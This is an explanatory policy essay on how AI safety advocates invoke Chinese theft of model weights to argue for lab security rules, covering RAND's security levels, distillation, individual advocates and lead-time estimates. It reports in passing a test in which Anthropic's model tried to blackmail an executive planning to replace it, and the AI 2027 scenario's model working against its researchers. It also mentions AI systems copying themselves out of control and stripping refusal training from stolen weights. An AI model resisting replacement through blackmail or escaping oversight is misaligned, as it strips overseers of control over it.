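# How AI safety advocates use the threat of Chinese theft to argue for security requirements

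## What model weights are and why their theft matters

Model weights are the numbers, learned in training, that make up an AI model. They are stored in computer files, and anyone who copies the files can run and alter the model. Two separate fears drive the American debate over how well AI companies should have to guard weights. Some people fear that a rival state, above all China, will copy the best American models and catch up. Others think that very capable models are dangerous no matter who has them, and want few copies to exist and few people to have them.

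Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley and is the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI on 30 September 2026. According to Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, the French version of a Reuters report, he warned that if a hostile non-state actor stole the weights of an advanced model, it could endanger all of humanity, and that if China stole them, it could wipe out the American lead in AI with a click. Khanna asked the companies for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to get their weights, and for an account of their defences. His two warnings depend on different facts about what a thief would obtain.

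### What a thief gains and still lacks

A developer makes weights by running a model over an enormous body of data and adjusting the model's numbers until its outputs improve. Nearly all the expense of building the model goes into producing those numbers. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the American research organisation RAND (2024), cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival reproducing such weights independently would need the computing power, data and improvements in method that went into them, but a thief needs far less. RAND lists the computing power to run the model, which it put at under half a cent for about 750 words of text, and the model's architecture, meaning the layout of the network before training. The architecture is hard to keep secret because it is small and many employees need to know it, and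 a thief might be able to work it out from the weights.

The thief also escapes the developer's supervision. A company that serves its model over the internet can watch for dangerous requests and close accounts. In a comment to a US agency, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, wrote that users who hold the weights can run the model without monitoring and cheaply remove the training that makes it refuse harmful requests (MIRI 2024). MIRI was writing about published weights, but the same is true of stolen ones. One working copy may be enough for a group that wants to do damage. Khanna's first reason therefore holds if the stolen model can do harm on the scale he describes.

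His second reason depends on more than having a working copy, because a national lead in AI consists of more than one model. To offer the stolen model to millions of users, or to train its successor, a country would also need large numbers of advanced chips and people who know how to keep such systems running. *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026), testimony to a congressional commission on China, compares stolen designs with working knowledge. A thief with the blueprints of an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the most advanced chips, would still struggle to build one, and keeping it running takes decades of experience that teams of engineers carry in their heads.

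In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND study, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write that a stolen weight file gives an adversary "immediate, deployable capability", whereas stolen know-how gives the capacity to build one frontier model after another. They report that the computing power a language model needs to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A stolen model therefore soon becomes outdated. Lohn told the commission that Chinese models have tended to be about half a year behind the leading American ones. On those figures, a single theft would close the gap immediately, but it would start to reopen with the developer's next release.

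The loss could last longer for two reasons. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the weights reveal some of the methods used to make them. Lohn describes American companies as aiming for systems that can improve themselves and so produce runaway advantages. A stolen model of that kind could help build its successor, and Khanna's "click" would then be much closer to the truth than it is for an ordinary chatbot.

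Once someone has copied a model's weights, the developer cannot get the copy back. Changing a stolen password makes it useless to the thief, but training a new model does not stop the old one from working for whoever has it. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which a model among the most capable of its time had leaked irreversibly. *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, from the newsletter Transpacifica, similarly argues that if Beijing ordered Chinese companies to withdraw a model whose weights they had published, the order would have no practical effect because copies would already be online. An intelligence service that stole weights would presumably keep them to itself, which would limit their spread, but the developer might never learn of the theft.

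### Theft, stolen know-how and distillation

Politicians often speak of China "stealing AI" without specifying what is being stolen. It could be a model's weights, the methods for making them, or the model's answers, and a defence that works for one may be useless for another.

Weight theft means copying the files, through a break-in, a bribed employee or some other breach. Frontier models are terabytes in size, so a company can help protect them by watching for large transfers and limiting how fast data leaves the machines that store them. RAND chose to concentrate on weights partly because they are valuable and a company can realistically centralise and secure them.

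Algorithmic secrets take up far less space than model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define them as the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, and find them scattered through code, documents, messages and people's memories. Experts at their workshop said that some of the field's most important ideas could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. The same experts ranked human intelligence, which includes bribing employees, coaxing secrets out of them and planting job candidates, as the most serious threat. But a stolen training method is of little use without the chips, data and engineers to carry it out, so this kind of theft mainly benefits organisations that are already strong.

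In distillation, a developer sends a powerful "teacher" model a large number of questions and trains a smaller "student" model to give similar answers, without using the teacher's weights. For its November 2026 article *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that distillation had moved from university experiments into mainstream industrial use. The article notes that distillation is not illegal and is common in other countries, and that it can pass on selected skills but cannot reproduce a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. When American officials complained about the practice to Chinese regulators in July, the regulators defended it as a standard technique. Lohn listed three US federal statutes, on computer intrusion,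 copyright and economic espionage, and found it uncertain whether any of them forbids distillation.

The difference matters for any rule on weight security because distillers use the model as customers. Guarding the weight file perfectly would not stop them, but limiting use and detecting suspicious accounts might. RAND's study covers "theft, copying, or mimicry", which includes distillation, and it recommends capping the number of queries from one set of credentials. Most of its recommendations, however, concern the weight files and the people and machines around them.

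Most of the publicly reported Chinese activity is distillation. Alper notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases, naming the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek, while few cases of stolen weights are known. Official reports do not always distinguish the two. In November 2026, a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and a partner committee found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities "extracted from American models", which could mean weight theft or distillation. Distillation uses a model's answers and does not require access to its weights, so evidence of distillation does not show that developers need to secure their weights better.

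Distillation and weight theft are connected, because a developer that withholds its best model from the public shuts out would-be distillers but makes stealing the weights more attractive. Lohn pointed out in April that outsiders could not try Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, so China would have to steal it to find out what it could do.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

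How much protection model weights need depends on who is trying to steal them. RAND's 2024 study sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", based on the people, time, money and existing access available for an operation. It then defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attacker each should withstand. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the same classes in 2026.

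| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Rough scale of one operation | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, basic encryption |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider with access | Software interfaces that hinder copying; an insider-threat programme |
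| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on the rate of output; four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Storage on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers of security |

The budget grows a millionfold from the first row to the last. Defenders have to do more at each level, in addition to every measure from the levels below.

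To decide what belonged at each level, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 ways to steal weights, in nine groups. They include exploiting unpatched software, guessing passwords, bribery, extortion, tampering with suppliers and armed break-ins. RAND found that attackers had already used the vast majority of them. Strong defences against one method don't make up for weak defences against another. A company with excellent software security, for example, can still lose its weights if an employee accepts a bribe.

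Khanna's two reasons correspond to different rows of this table. The criminal and terrorist groups he might have in mind as non-state thieves fall mostly under SL3. Chinese intelligence services fall under SL4, or under SL5 if Beijing made a particular model one of its highest priorities. A warning about China therefore supports a stricter and far more expensive standard than a warning about terrorists does, at least while terrorists lack a state's skills. A company that met the stricter standard would be protected against both.

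"Achieving SL5 is currently not possible," RAND wrote in 2024 about the strictest security level. It added that a company would probably need help from the national security community to put all the measures in place. Some of the necessary equipment did not yet exist, and parts of the work could take years. The experts disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some thought that the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The upper levels are best read as informed estimates of what it would take, not guarantees.

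### Where developers stand

Public statements about where AI companies now sit on this scale are vague. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the lower-level measures for protecting algorithmic secrets match practices that most frontier developers "might already be implementing". At the lowest levels, these measures largely overlap with those for protecting weights. For the top two levels, the researchers expected that companies would have to reorganise their work and might need government support. Lohn called the American developers "relative upstarts" with little experience as targets of sophisticated espionage, and said their business often depends on giving enormous numbers of people access to their technology.

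Neither statement rates a particular company, but together they suggest that basic protection is probably common and that protection against a determined state is much more doubtful. The cost of the upper levels is another reason to expect this. Members of Congress have been asking the companies directly. Five months before Khanna's letters, the Office of Senator Banks (2026) published letters asking nine companies, among other things, whether they could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models.

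### The China-theft argument

In its letters, Banks's office gives Chinese espionage as its only reason for concern. It describes a Communist Party that uses state programmes, infiltration and coercion to obtain technology on which American security and economic leadership depend, and it asks companies what they are doing about it. The China-theft argument goes further, holding that the law must make AI developers secure their models because the Chinese state will otherwise steal them. Neither set of letters imposes such a duty, and Khanna's sentence also gives a second reason, unrelated to China.

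That second reason is closer to the concerns of safety advocates, meaning researchers and groups whose main stated aim is to reduce severe harm from advanced AI. They would want tight control of weights even if China had no AI industry, because terrorists might steal them or an AI system might copy itself out of its developer's control. But many policymakers accept warnings about China more readily than warnings about AI, so an advocate who wants a legal duty on developers might get it sooner by leading with the Chinese threat. It is an open question whether this is a good strategy. The answer depends on whether the evidence of theft supports the claim, whether the claim leads to rules that also guard against the other dangers, and whether it pushes the United States and China into a faster and less careful race.

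## Who makes the China-theft argument, and is it a tactic?

Several groups that worry about advanced AI have warned American lawmakers that China is stealing it. Few have made the full China-theft argument, which concludes that the law should require developers to protect their AI. More often they have cited theft to support milder measures, such as official security advice, or different ones, such as limits on chip exports.

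Many people outside the safety movement also warn about Chinese theft. Mahmood (2026), of the conservative America First Policy Institute, testified to the House select committee on China in April and urged Congress to act against what he called an illicit Chinese campaign to acquire American AI capabilities. *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, starts from a forecast that AI will keep getting more powerful and concludes that the government has "a critical national security interest" in protecting American trade secrets in AI. A safety group that warns Congress about Chinese theft is therefore telling many listeners what they already believe, and the group may well believe it too.

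### What the groups asked for

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group, ran a campaign about the theft of AI models. On 5 March 2025, weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled American ones, ARI held an online panel on "AI model piracy". *You're Invited* (MacKenzie, 2025) advertised the panel to journalists and the public as a discussion of the threat that the theft of model weights poses to American leadership in AI. The speakers included researchers from RAND, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank.

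Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) used "piracy" for both the theft of model weights and distillation. *DeepSeek, Distillation, and AI IP Theft*, ARI's summary of a panel for policymakers, acknowledged that nobody had confirmed that DeepSeek distilled American models. LawAI, a legal research organisation, warns against equating distillation with theft and wants rules to focus on illegitimate access to models.

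The panel's recommendations were broad. ARI wanted to keep export controls on chips and to speed up construction of power plants and data centres. It also suggested that policymakers "encourage or mandate" customer identity checks by developers and cloud companies, and that they push developers to disclose how they protect their models. The last two measures come closest to a security mandate, but customer checks mainly hinder people who train their own models on another model's outputs, and neither measure would require a company to protect its weights to any particular standard.

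Later that year ARI endorsed the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, which would have the National Security Agency (NSA) write a "playbook" on protecting AI from theft and sabotage. The bill's sponsors included the two leaders of the House select committee on China. MacKenzie's *New Bill Would Create “AI Security Playbook”* presented the bill as protection against "foreign adversaries". ARI's president, Brad Carson, called it a first step toward "hardening lab security".

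ARI also had reasons other than China. MacKenzie reported in *Poll* that, a week after the panel, ARI's Doug Calidas credited the Trump administration with taking seriously the danger of adversaries "pirating" model weights, then called on Congress to do more about biological and chemical risks. None of these four publications mentions loss of control, meaning an AI system that people can no longer correct or stop. ARI describes its mission as public-interest advocacy on emerging technologies, which is broader than AI safety, so the omission doesn't show that it was hiding its main concern.

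Gladstone AI, a small firm that advises the government on AI risks, has addressed officials more than the public. The State Department commissioned Gladstone's first report for $250,000. *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) drew on conversations with more than 200 people in government and the AI industry. According to VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines*, the main threats Gladstone identified were the use of AI as a weapon and loss of control over it. Claims Journal (2024) reports that Gladstone's plan began with interim safeguards, followed by a new American regulator with legal powers and eventually international rules.

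Gladstone's second report, *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), examines a possible government-backed effort to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. It warns that Chinese-made parts could put "CCP trojan horses" into American data centres, and that security at the leading developers is far too weak to stop attacks that a hostile state prioritises. Gladstone said the full text circulated in the White House before it released a redacted version, Perrigo reported in TIME (*Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*). ARI cited Gladstone's findings when it endorsed the NSA playbook.

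Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, also discusses security, but without relying on China. Its December 2025 guide to the annual defence bill, *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act*, never names China and mentions theft by hostile states once, in describing work that the bill gives the NSA. Most of the guide is about misalignment, in which an AI system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Apollo explains that an insider or an outside attacker could cause misalignment by poisoning a model's training data, and that in military use this might lead to loss of control.

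Apollo called these problems "AI security hazards". It asked defence and intelligence agencies to test models for scheming (the covert pursuit of hidden aims) before acquiring them, and suggested doing so within the testing procedures they already use for other equipment. Apollo was using vocabulary suited to the Pentagon to describe the danger it exists to study.

Anthropic, a frontier developer, both sells advanced AI and warns about it. Jack Clark, a co-founder and its head of policy, testified to the House select committee on China in June 2025. His written statement, *Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2025), called winning the race with China "necessary but not sufficient" because the United States also has to "get safety right". The hearing transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025), records him describing a test in which Anthropic's own model,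 in a fictional company, tried to blackmail an executive who planned to replace it.

Clark asked the committee for stronger controls on chip exports, more federal capacity to test models, and faster adoption of AI by government agencies. He did not request a law on weight security in his opening statement. When Ro Khanna asked whether high-risk uses of AI should require independent verification, Clark replied that it was too early for mandates, according to Nimitz Tech's newsletter summary of the hearing, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025).

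In May 2026, while Trump was visiting China, Anthropic published a policy paper that called distillation a critical problem in the competition between the United States and China, according to IIPLA's *Policy experts urge measured response to Chinese AI model distillation practices*. This argument coincides with the company's commercial interest, since distillers copy what it sells.

The AI Policy Network lobbies Congress, while its sister organisation, the AI Policy Institute, handles research, polling and education. Congress.wiki's *AI Policy Network Inc* summarises the network's lobbying filings, which list its subject as the opportunities and risks of transformative AI, including "extreme public-safety risks from uncontrolled superintelligence". Mark Beall is president of the institute and of the network's government affairs work. He previously directed AI policy at the Pentagon, co-founded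 Gladstone and co-wrote its first report. He testified alongside Clark in June 2025. His case allows the closest look at whether talk of Chinese theft is a tactic.

### What would show a tactic

An advocate uses an argument tactically when she leads with it because it persuades her listeners, regardless of how much it matters to her. A 2025 commentary in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, cites loss of control and malicious users as dangers, and treats the possibility that China will overtake the United States, perhaps by espionage, as "at least as important". Someone who holds all these views can honestly lead with any of them.

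None of the organisations described here is publicly known to have admitted that it talks about China because warnings about AI itself don't persuade people. Such an admission, for example in a strategy memo or an interview, would be the clearest proof that the argument is a tactic.

Without an admission, the evidence has to come from comparing a group's statements to different audiences. If a group warned Congress only about Chinese spies and its donors only about uncontrollable machines, that would be a strong sign of a tactic. A difference in emphasis would be much weaker evidence. ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence and does not argue from Chinese theft, illustrates how much variation is normal. It says that its American work informs lawmakers about "global and national security risks" from superintelligent AI, while a report aimed partly at donors describes its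 purpose as averting "extinction risks" (ControlAI, 2026). Both phrases refer to the same danger, but the first is more familiar to lawmakers.

Timing is also evidence of whether the argument is a tactic. Donald Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. A group that had said little about Chinese theft until then and talked of little else afterwards would look opportunistic, unless some other event could explain the change.

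### One advocate before several audiences

In a talk dated 31 May 2025, less than four weeks before the hearing, Beall addressed technologists and policymakers at an event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (Beall, 2025) covered much the same ground as his testimony. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. In 2026 the AI Policy Institute appealed for donations on Manifund, a charity funding site, and *Support the AI Policy Institute for AGI preparedness polling and education* describes the testimony to supporters.

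| Audience | On China | On loss of control | Main requests | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technologists and policymakers, May 2025 | Chinese military researchers freely buy, steal and download American technology | AGI matters more than competition with China | Government security rules at AI labs; limits on publishing powerful weights; an AGI treaty | Beall |
| House select committee on China, June 2025 | The Chinese military freely buys, steals and downloads American technology | Humanity is in a second race, "against time", to keep control of superintelligence | Protection of American technology; classified tests for loss of control; a narrow dialogue with China | House Select Committee on the CCP |
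| Donors, 2026 | No mention | The organisation's focus, and its description of the June testimony | Money for research, polling and education | Manifund |

Beall used almost the same sentence about theft with the technologists as with the committee. He also spoke openly to the committee about superintelligence and loss of control, which took up a large part of his short statement. Both audiences would have heard both of his reasons.

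Their order of importance changed. He told the technologists that AGI mattered more than the rivalry with China, that the United States probably needed a "grand bargain" with Beijing, and that the race to AGI could only be "survived". He promised the committee a path to American "dominance" and "victory". He recommended talks with China only if uncontrollable systems seemed close, and he assured members that he was not proposing to send Facebook friend requests. One would expect these adjustments from a speaker who knew that the committee was hostile to the Chinese Communist Party.

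Beall's requests differed between audiences in a way one would not expect if he were using Chinese theft as a tactic to win a security mandate. He told the technologists that frontier labs needed a modified version of "national security industrial program protocols", apparently meaning rules like those for contractors who handle classified information. This comes closest to the full China-theft argument of all the statements described here, but he left it out of his opening statement to Congress. Later in the hearing, Representative Ashley Hinson asked about espionage and leaks of AI models, which was an ideal opportunity to ask for a law on lab security. According to Nimitz Tech, Beall instead asked Congress to close a loophole that lets Chinese users rent restricted chips through cloud services, and to deal with the open release of powerful American models.

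Beall also did not need China to make the committee listen to warnings about AI itself, because at least one influential member was already worried about loss of control. Before Beall spoke, the senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, had played a clip from *The Matrix* of humans fighting machines, then announced that he was working on a bill to require AGI to be "aligned with human values".

In its appeal to donors, the AI Policy Institute described Beall's remarks at the hearing as focused on AGI and loss of control, although his first proposal to the committee was to stop China from harvesting American technology. The institute measured its success by how many members of Congress now discuss AGI, superintelligence or loss of control without dismissing them, and put the number at over 30. Nothing in the appeal suggests that weight security is a goal. This supports the idea that the organisation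 cares most about loss of control and uses China as an additional argument for certain listeners. But a fundraiser would also describe the testimony this way to donors who worry about AGI, even if Beall gave both dangers equal weight.

His later conduct fits what he told both audiences. In the spring of 2026, he went to China with two other policy researchers, two weeks before Trump met Xi Jinping there. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) wrote in *Ahead of Beijing* that they had gone to make "the American case" on loss of control. A year earlier, he had proposed such talks to a congressional committee set up to counter the Chinese Communist Party, which suggests he wasn't only trying to frighten the committee.

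Beall uses vaguer language when he addresses the general public. Commenting on a poll for the AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026), he said that powerful AI "cannot fall into the wrong hands". The phrase could refer to Beijing or to terrorists, so a voter who fears either can agree with it.

### Before and after the change of government

Gladstone shows the clearest change in emphasis between the two administrations. Under Joe Biden it wrote about weapons and loss of control, and GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* introduced an interview with one of its founders as a discussion of how to avoid the end of humanity. Under Trump it wrote about Chinese espionage and a national superintelligence project. Those two headlines alone would suggest that the firm had found a new argument for a new audience.

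But Gladstone was worried about theft before Trump's return. Its 2024 report listed the theft of American AI by foreign actors among its concerns, according to WORLD's *Report commissioned by Biden administration gives dire warning about AI*. In June of that year, five months before the election, Edouard Harris told an anecdote about how poorly people at one AI lab understood technology theft by China, The Washington Times (2024) reported. The two reports also had different subjects, and a study of how to run a secret national project naturally covers spies more than a survey of what could go wrong with AI does. After that study came out, Harris and his brother Jeremie discussed both espionage and the control of AI with an audience of AI enthusiasts on a podcast, The Cognitive Revolution's *Securing Superintelligence*, so they had not dropped their earlier concern about control.

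The timing is also hard to interpret because, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, DeepSeek released its R1 model on the same day that Trump revoked Biden's order. ARI said DeepSeek prompted its piracy panel. A group that started talking about Chinese copying in early 2025 may have been responding to the new president, the new Chinese model, or both.

Beall and Anthropic spoke about national security well before January 2025. In early 2024 Beall was warning of an "AI 9/11" and working with a Republican consultant to set up what he called the first AI safety Super PAC. VentureBeat's *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety* quotes him calling the PAC bipartisan and saying that lawmakers should "protect natural security", presumably a slip for "national security". He may have been preparing early for a conservative audience, but a former Pentagon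 official might be expected to talk this way anyway.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a 2024 essay that a group of allied countries should develop AI quickly while denying their rivals advanced chips. In this view, staying ahead of China is part of making AI safe. Clark similarly told the committee that Americans could manage the risk of misbehaving AI at home but not in China. For people who think this way, the China argument and the safety argument are less distinct than their critics assume.

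### What critics infer about motives

Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer of an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." She also asked whose agendas the rivalry serves. Anyone who wants something from Congress may be tempted to invoke China, but her remark does not identify a safety group that has done so for that reason.

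The article it appears in is mainly about technology companies, and many of its examples concern efforts to avoid regulation. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its suggestions for Trump's AI plan, including to support looser copyright rules. The evidence of tactical use is stronger for OpenAI than for any of the safety groups, because OpenAI attached the same threat to every item on its list, even when the connection was remote.

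Transformer reports that Open Philanthropy, a safety-minded foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded work at RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two institutions that appear to have influenced Biden's policy of restricting China's access to chips. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. But the officials and researchers in the article seem to have been convinced that the first country to build AGI would gain lasting dominance. Transformer acknowledges that some people who promote the idea of a race are "true believers with legitimate concerns".

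Some people inside the safety movement are also uneasy. *Are you here to win or the win the race?* is a post on a forum for effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with close ties to AI safety. It distinguishes people who want to slow AI down and supervise its developers from people who want the United States to stay ahead of China to allow more time to make AI safe. The author suggests that Open Philanthropy and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, may be among the latter, and admits to trusting such organisations less and doubting whether to cooperate with them.

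The post's author assumes that these organisations sincerely want to beat China, and fears that they will come to care more about winning than about safety.

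## The case for arguing from Chinese theft

An advocate whose main worry is uncontrollable AI can have good reasons to talk to Congress about Chinese spies. The case for doing so rests on four premises:

1. China's intelligence services can steal the best American models and will try hard to do it.
2. Developers need strong security whichever danger one fears most, because the same measures hinder spies, terrorists and runaway AI systems.
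3. Lawmakers and defence officials, who can force developers to act, take the Chinese threat seriously.
4. The United States can spend a lead that is safe from theft on caution.

An advocate who accepts all four can describe the threat truthfully, ask for a measure she wants anyway, and gain time for safety research. If nobody uses the lead to proceed more carefully, security still keeps models away from terrorists but does little to delay the systems she fears most.

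### Aschenbrenner on locking down the labs

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, made most of this argument in 2024. *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, starts from the forecast that American companies might build AGI by about 2027. He expected AI systems to take over AI research soon afterwards and improve very quickly, which he called an intelligence explosion. He thought even a few months' lead at that stage could mean a decisive military advantage.

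The theft he fears most would happen just before that point. China would copy a model that can do AI research and could immediately use it to start its own intelligence explosion, even if its own models had been far behind. Chinese developers might then skip safety precautions to win, and American developers would have to hurry too. A theft could therefore lead to disaster even if the United States finished slightly ahead.

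Aschenbrenner argues that theft would reduce the time available for safety research. He writes that an American project with a lead of one to two years could take an extra six months during the intelligence explosion for research on preventing misalignment, while a lead of one to two months would leave "no room at all to get safety right".

He also wanted security for reasons that don't depend on competition with China. He feared theft by terrorists, and he thought developers would need computers cut off from the internet to build and test a system that might turn against them.

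Aschenbrenner argued that companies wouldn't solve the problem alone, because security that slowed one company's research by 10% would put it at a disadvantage, even though the country would be better off if all of them accepted the delay. This makes his warning about theft an argument for government action. He wanted isolated data centres guarded like military bases, intense vetting of researchers, and a rule that several people must approve any code before it runs. He cited a security expert who thought that even with an all-out private effort to protect the weights, China could probably still steal them if it made the theft its top priority.

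He gives stronger evidence of what spies can do than of what China has taken. He lists operations by states and criminals, such as the theft of 22 million American security clearance files. His main example from AI is the prosecution of a Chinese national accused of taking Google's code, not model weights, by pasting it into a notes application and saving it as PDFs. He also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who said China was downloading all American AI research every night but called this an assumption.

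*High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025), a War on the Rocks commentary, also cites a former FBI director's statement that the bureau was opening a new China-related counterintelligence case every 12 hours. That figure makes attempts to steal from AI companies very plausible, but it doesn't show that anyone has stolen a leading model.

### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) turns a similar chain of events into a month-by-month scenario. Its leading American company, the fictional OpenBrain, reaches only SL2 on RAND's scale in early 2026 and SL3 by the middle of that year, when China's leading developer is about six months behind. Chinese leaders think they may be able to steal the weights only once, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. They have to decide whether to steal the current model or wait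 for a better one.

In the scenario "AI 2027", Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February 2027. The model triples the pace at which OpenBrain, a fictional American company, finds better training methods. Using an insider's credentials, the spies copy the model's weights in about 25 pieces from different servers in under two hours. The White House has just added security requirements to OpenBrain's contract, but too late to prevent the theft. The US government retaliates with cyberattacks that do little damage, and both countries reposition military forces around Taiwan.

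The theft affects safety seven months later. OpenBrain's researchers find signs that a newer model, Agent-4, is working against them, and they ask the company to stop using it until they understand what is wrong. Its leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and China is only two months behind. The chief executive proposes more safety training and monitoring while work continues at almost full speed. The story then splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending.

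The scenario clearly explains how the theft of a model could take away a company's chance to pause, but it is fiction, and Kokotajlo and colleagues warn that their forecast is much less well grounded after 2026. It also gives a reason to doubt that the same security works against every danger. OpenBrain puts Agent-4, the system it most needs to contain, in charge of its cybersecurity, partly because the risk of Chinese infiltration is so high. The government's security clearances do further harm, as some employees who sympathise with AI safety lose their jobs because officials fear they might become whistleblowers.

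### One measure, several reasons

In the 1990s the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for cases where people who disagree about fundamental principles still agree on what to do. For example, three people might support a law to protect an endangered species because one values nature for its own sake, another wants stable ecosystems and the third hopes to find new medicines. They can pass the law without deciding whose reason is best. Sunstein thought that courts and legislatures rely on such agreements all the time, because people with different beliefs would otherwise struggle to settle anything.

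Weight security is a good candidate for this kind of agreement. A senator who wants to beat China, an official who fears bioterrorism and a researcher who fears that an AI system will copy itself can all support limiting which employees have access to the weights. They can do so without hiding their own reasons or adopting someone else's.

The agreement covers only the measure, however, and how strict it should be depends on the reasons for it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want companies to protect weights against well-resourced terrorists and against employees who might release a model for ideological reasons, but they call security that could keep out a superpower "implausible". Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI.

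They object mainly to the time it could take to build such defences, possibly years, and to the loss of researchers. They estimate that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies, and removing them would send their skills abroad. They also think that publishing the weights of a model able to help make weapons of mass destruction could be far worse than having a rival superpower steal them, because terrorists are much more likely than a superpower to use biological weapons.

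On RAND's scale, Hendrycks and colleagues ask for roughly SL3, while Aschenbrenner asks for SL5. All of them could support a bill that required access controls and insider-threat programmes, but one that required isolated sites and security clearances for every researcher would divide them. Some specialists are more hopeful about the stricter standard. In *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, a leader of the SL5 Task Force described a group of about 40 people from across the industry who want to give American developers the option of SL5 within three years.

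Arnold argues most directly that lawmakers will respond to the Chinese threat. He wants government-audited data centres, secrecy rules and personnel vetting for high-risk models, and he expects resistance from an administration that prefers light regulation. A national security framing, he writes, "may attract enough support from defense-minded lawmakers" to make progress possible. He points to congressional hearings on Chinese theft, which show that lawmakers are interested but not that they would vote for a mandate. Polls can partly test whether the framing persuades.

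Arnold would also present the spending as a government investment that strengthens the leading AI companies financially, which would make it easier for them to accept the rules. For an advocate who wants AI development to slow down, this would have a serious drawback, because the same partnerships could help the companies build more powerful models.

### What a protected lead is worth

A simple calculation, using illustrative chances of theft, shows how much of the American lead better security might preserve. Suppose the leading American developer is 18 months ahead of China, the middle of Aschenbrenner's range of one to two years. Suppose also that China has a 50% chance of stealing the developer's best model, and that a theft would cut the lead to one month. The expected lead is then half of 18 months plus half of one month, or 9.5 months. Better security that lowered the chance of theft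 to 10% would raise the expected lead to 16.3 months.

Better security would then save 6.8 months of lead on average, because it would cut the chance of theft by 40 percentage points and a theft would take away 17 months. That is slightly more than the extra half-year Aschenbrenner wanted for alignment research. If the lead were shorter, a theft would take away less time, so the same improvement in security would save less.

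Recent estimates of the lead are much shorter than 18 months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models, so this gap is a rough measure of the American lead.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two Chinese models performed about as well on hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for cyber tasks.

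| Lead before a theft | Basis | Expected lead at 50% chance of theft | Expected lead at 10% chance | Gain from security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | Middle of Aschenbrenner's range | 9.5 months | 16.3 months | 6.8 months |
| 4 months | Epoch AI, general ability | 2.5 months | 3.7 months | 1.2 months |
| 4 to 7 months | AISI, cyber tasks | 2.5 to 4.0 months | 3.7 to 6.4 months | 1.2 to 2.4 months |
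| 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI, cyber tasks | 3.5 to 4.0 months | 5.5 to 6.4 months | 2.0 to 2.4 months |

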